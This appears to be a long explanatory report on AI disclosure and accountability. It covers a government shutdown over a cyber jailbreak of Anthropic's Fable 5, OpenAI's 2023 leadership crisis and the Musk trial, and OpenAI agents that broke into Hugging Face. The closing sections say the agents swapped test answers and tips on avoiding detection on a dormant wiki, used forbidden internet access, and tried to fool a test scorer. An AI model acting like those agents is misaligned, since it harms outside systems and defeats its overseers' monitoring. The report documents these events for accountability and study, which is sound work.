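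Dozens of security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that a comparable OpenAI model was not covered by the order. They knew the field well, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. They also use such models in their work, so they had a practical interest in regaining access to Fable 5.

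The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but that verdict is about the safeguards as a whole, which could still have a weakness. CAISI also belongs to the department that had imposed the controls and was now lifting them. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

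Everyone known to have assessed Amazon's report was either a party to the dispute or had gained access to the report through one. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by a Washington think tank four days before the controls ended, still described the severity as contested. The evidence so far favors Anthropic, because the company named the models that gave the same results and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. Officials never publicly explained which dangerous ability Amazon had unlocked.

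A later test by outsiders supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are generally strong. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for less than $300. FAR.AI published this in late July, after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards, so it does not prove that the June version would have done as well. Still, the industry's warnings had drawn the government's attention to one of the better protected models. Officials could reply that weak safeguards matter less on a model that is worse at hacking.

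### What officials already knew

The method was new, but Fable 5 was already known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's technical document on Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also publicly claimed a jailbreak soon after the release, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that his post did not show one.

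The same British institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours of work. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests, so it is normally much more serious than a narrow one like Amazon's. The US government put no export controls on GPT-5.5. This may be partly because officials considered it less capable than Mythos, and partly because of who gave the warning about Fable 5. Few outside researchers can reach a Treasury Secretary by phone, and Sacks described the source of the warning as a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government.

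### Amazon's motives and the government's

Amazon's warning is more believable than a pure rival's would have been because Amazon had a lot to lose. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and it sold Fable 5 through its cloud service until the shutdown. But the order limited Amazon's losses by leaving Anthropic's other models on sale, and Amazon also had competing interests in its own models and its planned investment in OpenAI.

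A cloud company also has ordinary reasons to make such a call. Hackers using Fable 5 might have attacked Amazon's systems or its customers'. Amazon could have shared the blame for harm done with a model it resold, and it does a great deal of business with the government. Commercial rivalry would have led to the same call, so the call alone doesn't establish Amazon's motive. Two details count against rivalry as the main motive. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Jassy extended his concern to every leading developer. Both details come from an account that relies partly on people familiar with Amazon. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that some employees joked that the company had "snitched".

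The other five companies are harder to judge because the published reports do not name them. If each ran its own tests, officials had strong confirmation that the safeguards were weak, but if they had only heard about Amazon's result, officials were counting one piece of evidence six times. CNAS wrote that officials had received reports of researchers at "several other companies" jailbreaking the model, which makes it more likely that the companies ran their own tests. It is still unclear whether they all found the same method or whether any found something worse.

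The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it.

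A second quarrel was over access to Mythos. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive the model. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties, and Anthropic says it quickly cut off access when asked. Axios reported that the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before Amazon's report. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

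Sacks and a White House official both denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter oversight of AI, doubted that objective security concerns were the real motive. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The NSA's reported lobbying is the most revealing detail because it means part of the government wanted the controls before Amazon's researchers had tested the new model. Officials may have treated the researchers' finding more as an opportunity to act than as a reason to.

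### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic argued afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, and published an early version at the start of July. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores.

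| Measure | What the grader asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nowhere, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | More than one, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | The prompting was simple, but the scripts needed several manual steps |
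| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | Fairly easily, and more so after the press described it |

Under the draft rules, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

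On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding is therefore a CJS-0, and the other three measures don't count. If a different grader decided that the exploit demonstration gave an attacker even slight help, all four scores would count, and the last could be high. The result depends almost entirely on the first measure, and so on which tools the grader uses for comparison. Anthropic ran that comparison itself in June, and then wrote a scale on which the finding that had just shut down its best model scores zero. The rule is still sensible, because a criminal gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what a freely available model does without any trick. But the grader should be someone other than the developer, and should test the method on hard problems as well as those in the original report.

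The draft protects against lenient grading in one way, by letting a grader raise the final level above the calculated score but not lower it. A grader may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak relies on a basic ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris thought this was true of Amazon's finding, because a model that can repair flaws has to be able to recognise them. Within weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time.

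CNAS proposed four measures of its own: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it keeps working in long conversations and when the model works independently, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. A jailbreak that only unlocked abilities already available elsewhere would score low on the third measure but would still be assessed on the others. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and then grade it, which would have answered the main question left open in June.

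On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the security industry's scoring system for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, much as Anthropic's draft did. Five months after the order, a common scale was still only a proposal.

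### What the warning changed

The new classifier is the most direct result, and it probably did little for safety. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. The user therefore still gets an answer unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 intervene. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work, and in July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". In October Anthropic offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), but its general models still refused most cybersecurity work.

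Anthropic gave outside researchers a better way to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, through a channel that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* credited the channel to outside pressure after the shutdown. Anthropic does not pay for reports made through the channel, which does not cover biological or chemical dangers.

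Anthropic also made a set of commitments to the US government.

- Designated agencies will get earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before release.
- Anthropic will notify officials when it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and let them test its repairs.
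- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of these commitments continued existing work. The second matters most here, because officials should now hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic without waiting for a partner to report it. But the commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic gives the information to the government privately.

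Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for models that people use over the internet. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company thinking of reporting a jailbreak of a competitor's model now had to consider that officials might also restrict its own next model.

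In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it sets a threshold for withdrawing a model after a report like Amazon's.

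## OpenAI's 2023 leadership dispute and the Musk lawsuit that reopened it

The facts behind OpenAI's leadership crisis took much longer to emerge than Amazon's warning, which reached officials within two days of Fable 5's release. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. The directors gave a short explanation and kept nearly all their evidence private. Over the next two and a half years, parts of it came out through former employees, the press and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then had his own AI company, xAI.

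OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later moved its commercial work into a for-profit company, which the nonprofit's board was meant to oversee. The directors relied heavily on Altman to tell them what that company was doing.

### What executives told the directors

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They had already discussed Altman with him and asked for supporting screenshots. On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, describes how he wrote the memo. (In a deposition, lawyers for both sides question a witness under oath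 before the trial.)

Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, but had waited for a board on which Altman's friends were not an obvious majority. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A quarrel among executives had produced a detailed record of Altman's conduct, but Sutskever tried to keep outsiders from seeing it. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

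Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also relied on her for stories that he never checked. Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati also believed that the payments company Stripe had more or less fired Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever did not ask Brockman whether this was true. It "didn't occur to me", he testified. In the memo he suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether they had done so.

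One section of the memo was about safety review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that was supposed to examine new models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought about the committee's role. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo later put the allegation more bluntly. Piedmont Exedra reported that he accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one.

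Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, he said he didn't know. She also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, and Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what Murati told him, but it can't establish that anyone skipped the review. The committee's records would be much better evidence of whether the review took place.

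Another incident was easier to verify. In 2022 Microsoft showed some Bing users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the test as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Windows Central, relaying another report, said that Altman had failed to tell the board about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel denied this. If the report is right, the directors had two separate complaints, that Microsoft had released the model without a review and that Altman had not told them.

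### What the public heard

The board publicly said that Altman had not been candid with the directors, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recalled six months later. Its explanation did not mention GPT-4 Turbo, India or the memo, so people had to guess what he had concealed, and one rumour involved a secret project called Q*. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's account unless the directors cared about the India test mainly as evidence that they couldn't trust what they were told.

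Few insiders wanted to say more. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares in a sale the company had arranged, and McCauley later testified that the board gave way after Microsoft worked to restore Altman and employees sided with him. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but she testified, as The Standard reported, that she had wanted him to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had been afraid the company would fall apart.

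Toner's public criticism of OpenAI had already put her board seat at risk. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised Anthropic and implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever testified that he found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He and Altman discussed removing her, and at one point he supported it. Although he and Toner soon sided against Altman, he thought a director should not publicly compare the company unfavourably with a competitor.

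On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, according to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and run the combined company. He did not know which side had suggested it. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, joined a call and were enthusiastic, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. The Amodeis had been senior executives at OpenAI until 2020. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that they had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They knew Altman well and ran a rival company, but these remarks were about his character and appeared in a book published some five years after they left.

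Microsoft had several opportunities to disclose the India test. In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot made headlines by telling a journalist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained publicly about the chatbot's behaviour on 23 November 2022. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". In a statement published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, a few weeks before Altman's dismissal, Microsoft (2023) said that the joint committee's process was to review models before their first release, and that the company had followed this process for GPT-4. Most readers would have assumed that no member of the public had used GPT-4 before the committee approved it.

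### A denial and its reversal

The India test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described it to The New York Times (Roose, 2024). He was promoting an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the committee's approval. By his account, the committee learned about the test after complaints that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

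Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he corrected himself, saying that further research had found that Bing "did run a small flight", or limited trial, that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The committee had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

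Kokotajlo's main claim was therefore true, even though he had heard it second-hand. Microsoft's confirmation is strong evidence because the company had good reason to stand by its first answer. But Shaw's statement does not establish that the user who complained in November 2022 was talking to GPT-4, since Microsoft had been testing other models in India for two years. It also does not explain why the committee allowed the wider release.

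The false denial had consequences even though Microsoft withdrew it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written that week, found the former employees' case thin and noted that Microsoft disputed the India claim. NZ Herald republished the original article, and its copy still carries the denial without a correction. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, because a company as large as Microsoft can easily lose track of what went into a small trial, but no outsider could check.

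Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had a commercial reason to reveal the test, because Microsoft had run it and their joint committee had failed to stop the wider release. The person who revealed it had no product to protect and had been willing to lose shares worth about $1.7 million to be free to criticise OpenAI. His disclosure came too late to affect the release. If the public had known in late 2022 that Microsoft was testing an unreviewed model and that a user was already complaining, Microsoft might have faced pressure to fix the chatbot before launching it in February.

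In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Jan Leike was leaving OpenAI, where he co-led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control. He wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that safety researchers were giving up on the company. Only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, was leaving and had complained of growing limits on what he could publish.

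### How Musk obtained the evidence

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He started xAI in 2023. In March 2024 he sued in a California state court, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for the public benefit (Beaty and O'Brien, 2024). A few months later he took the case to federal court, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

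Musk could use discovery because his donations to the OpenAI nonprofit gave him a legal claim. A company cannot normally sue another just for being careless with AI. Google has much more money than xAI and just as much reason to want OpenAI to do badly, but it never donated to the nonprofit and could not have brought this case. Musk could also afford the lawsuit. One of his expert witnesses charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000, and another charged $5,000 an hour.

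Witnesses can't simply refuse to take part in discovery, as they can refuse an interview with a journalist. But Sutskever's deposition shows how much they and their lawyers can still withhold.

- A party gets only what it asks for. Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. They had not handed it over because, they said, Musk's side had never requested it. Musk's lawyers disagreed and said they would take the matter to the judge.
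- The evidence has to bear on the dispute. Sutskever's lawyer objected again and again that questions about the board's conduct in 2023 were a waste of time. OpenAI's lawyer could ask them only because the magistrate judge had ruled that the dismissal was relevant.
- A lawyer can tell a witness not to answer. Sutskever acknowledged that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not say how large it was.
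- The parties can keep testimony confidential. Sutskever's side had marked his "highly confidential" from the start. The published transcript jumps from page 132 to page 166, and later from page 169 to page 300.

A settlement can also end a case before the public hears anything. The Standard reported that Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial began.

Despite these limits, the deposition is more useful than the memo, because lawyers with opposing interests questioned the memo's author, Sutskever. Musk's lawyer asked about Altman's alleged lies. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew each claim in the memo. He admitted that he had not checked the accusations, which came out only because OpenAI wanted to discredit them. Dewatripont and Tirole argued that two advocates will find more evidence than a lone investigator, and the deposition largely fits their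 argument.

Sutskever's interests were mixed. He had founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but his stake in OpenAI had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Eddy also asked him about a March 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal. He confirmed its report that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. He said the article was wrong that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer when Altman went, because he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The Journal had no power to compel evidence, but it had published the main point six months before he testified, and the deposition corrected a detail.

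### What witnesses said at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The most direct testimony about safety came from Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on the AGI readiness team that Brundage led. She said the company had gradually shifted its focus from research, with frequent discussion of safety, to products. In 2024 it dissolved her team and the superalignment team. OpenAI let members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left.

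She also cited the India test. According to TechCrunch, she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her claim is more believable because it is modest. A company that skips a review when little is at stake may do so again with a dangerous model, but nobody at the trial showed that the test had hurt anyone.

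OpenAI's lawyers then got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had not worked at xAI, so her opinion is weak evidence about that company. It was consistent with tests that July, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attacks and xAI's Grok 4.5 did not. Her concession weakened the idea that Musk was suing because of safety, but not her account of OpenAI.

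Murati's recorded testimony was more about Altman than about AI. She described her concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he undermined her and sometimes deceived her and others. She did not mention a dangerous model in that statement. By then she had a competing start-up, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, which helped him.

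In a video deposition, McCauley described complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. She said the directors could not trust what Altman told them and that he had, for example, misled another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had expressed "extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without consulting it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that former directors testified they dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Altman told the jury that he believed he was completely trustworthy.

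The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo remained unresolved. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School paid by Musk's side, said that no board should accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was testifying about good governance, and Molo had told him to assume that the alleged facts were true. Someone who read only a headline about his testimony might think an independent expert had found that Altman skipped the review.

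The public relied on reporters for much of this, and their accounts sometimes differ. According to Bloomberg, Murati said that Musk was "creating chaos" among executives, but according to the Reuters report in The Standard, she said this about Altman. Reuters is probably right, because Sutskever used the same phrase about Altman in his memo, which relied on Murati.

### A rival as plaintiff

OpenAI argued throughout that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted. Musk denied this. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, remove Altman and Brockman, and award about $150 billion in damages. The damages would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk, but xAI would have gained a great deal from the disruption. In 2025 he had also made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI.

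Musk's conduct before the lawsuit fits OpenAI's argument fairly well. When he left the board in 2018, Zilis, who was working for him and advising OpenAI, asked whether she should "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing". He said yes, and told her he would try to recruit some of OpenAI's staff for Tesla. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) carried reports of this exchange from the trial. Zilis served on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 and is the mother of four of Musk's children. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him after becoming a director. In the trial evidence, the information she passed on earlier was mainly about funding, company structure and people. Musk had an unusually good source inside OpenAI for a time, and he appears to have used it for business.

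Musk also seemed to know little about how OpenAI manages risk. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked him about the "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he replied, "Why would it be a card?" Musk argued that a for-profit company could not be safe, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit too.

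Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company "in the exact same space". Limiting the trial this way made legal sense because the claims were about promises to a charity. The court admitted evidence about safety when it helped to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. As a result, the jury heard about reviews and safety teams, but little about what any particular OpenAI model could do.

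Each side had reasons to be careful about what it brought up. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent, but according to Axios, nobody raised this directly in the first week. Axios suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving the subject for later, or avoiding it because the law on what chatbots do is so unsettled. A company that sells a chatbot may not want a court to decide how far developers are liable for its output.

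Musk's companies also sued for reasons unrelated to safety. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, but a San Francisco judge dismissed the case in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### How long each fact took to come out

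The main facts became public at very different speeds. The delays below are approximate and run from the event.

| Fact | What it concerns | When it happened | First public | Under oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing users in India received results from an unreviewed version of GPT-4 | Safety | 2022 | June 2024 (a year and a half) | May 2026 (three and a half years) |
| Altman allegedly misled Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Safety and character, still unproven | 2023 | 2025 (a year and a half) | October 2025 (two years) |
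| OpenAI closed two safety teams | Safety | 2024 | 2024 (days or weeks) | May 2026 (up to two years) |
| The board was not consulted about releasing ChatGPT | Control | November 2022 | May 2024 (a year and a half) | May 2026 (three and a half years) |
| Altman was not candid with the directors | Character | By November 2023 | November 2023 (at once, without details) | October 2025 (two years) |

In every row, the public knew the basic fact before the sworn evidence came out. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) likewise described the attacks on the two men's characters as "not new". Discovery mainly made existing claims more reliable by replacing unnamed sources with named witnesses. It also showed how little Sutskever had verified.

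The lawsuit added less information about safety. Former employees had already described the departures and the India test, and Microsoft had confirmed the test two years before the trial. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is the safety claim most likely to have needed a court to settle it, but the trial ended without a finding on it.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that they took two hours. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its conclusion and dismissed the claims. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jurors found that Musk had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline.

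The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline for suing, so the verdict leaves open whether Altman broke any promise or misled the board. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His lawyer told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the charity claim was "quite strong" and that no one had ruled against it. An appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on questions of fact, such as when Musk learned of the plans.

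Gonzalez Rogers said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). If she had dismissed the case before the trial because of the deadline, Campbell would not have testified, and the public might never have seen the recordings of Murati and McCauley.

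## The Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki, and who disclosed them

Musk's lawsuit mostly brought out sworn evidence about events two or three years old. Outsiders learned about two incidents in the summer of 2026 much sooner after they happened, and without a court case. Both involved OpenAI's agents, AI models that work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. In July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Starting in May, others had turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board, where they swapped test answers and advice on avoiding detection. OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it, but did not publicly acknowledge the wiki activity until after Reuters had reported it.

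### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Its security team had tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so the team used a downloadable model on its own computers instead.

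OpenAI had missed several chances to find the problem first. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that in late May one of its teams had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led them to a server that agents had taken over. OpenAI shut the server down and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. It resumed testing on 7 July, before the managers in charge of incident response understood what the agents' messages meant.

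After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. Two days later, another alert revealed strange activity in OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

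OpenAI went public the next day. It deserves some credit for speed, but it had little choice. Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI and had already gone to law enforcement, so it would probably have identified the source soon.

Rivalry with OpenAI can't explain Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it had caught. It did have some commercial reason to embarrass OpenAI, since it distributes free models that compete with OpenAI's paid ones. But once it knew the agent was OpenAI's, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He also asked OpenAI to release edited records of what the agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*).

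### The executives who asked and the investigators who looked

Some executives at other AI companies wanted more detail than OpenAI gave in its brief first account. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that John Schulman had called for a detailed transcript. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, warned that the industry should expect more such incidents. Toner, the former OpenAI director, also wanted fuller disclosure.

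None of them supplied new facts about the break-in. Schulman and Toner had once been insiders, but by July 2026 they had to ask the same questions as everyone else. On the day Forlini's article appeared, OpenAI promised a technical report. The company was already facing questions from journalists and safety researchers, so it is hard to tell whether the executives' demands made any difference.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had published 13 points he wanted OpenAI to address. OpenAI then let him and two METR researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the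 attack.

OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to steal answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent from attacking the scorer.

OpenAI controlled much of what METR could examine and publish. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' recorded reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stated that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR has no product to protect, but it depends on developers' goodwill, and it admitted that worry about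 discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement in drafting and editing.

The investigation had little chance of uncovering the wiki, because it covered a period that began four days after most of the activity there had stopped. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of excluding the wiki from the investigation. The dates also have an innocent explanation, since agents had taken control on 26 June of the server that OpenAI later shut down, and that was a natural place to begin an inquiry into the break-in.

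### How Nightingale found the wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from a group led by Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the internet for other agents. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of website agents might be able to post on. The model's suggestions included the old software behind DseWiki, a German site for programmers.

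DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in the decade before agents began posting there on 24 May, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 2 June a moderator took the posts for spam and removed them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and when the moderator deleted pages, they created backups. Visitors using OpenAI's internet addresses came to the site on 21 and 22 June. The posting then stopped, apart from a brief burst in early July.

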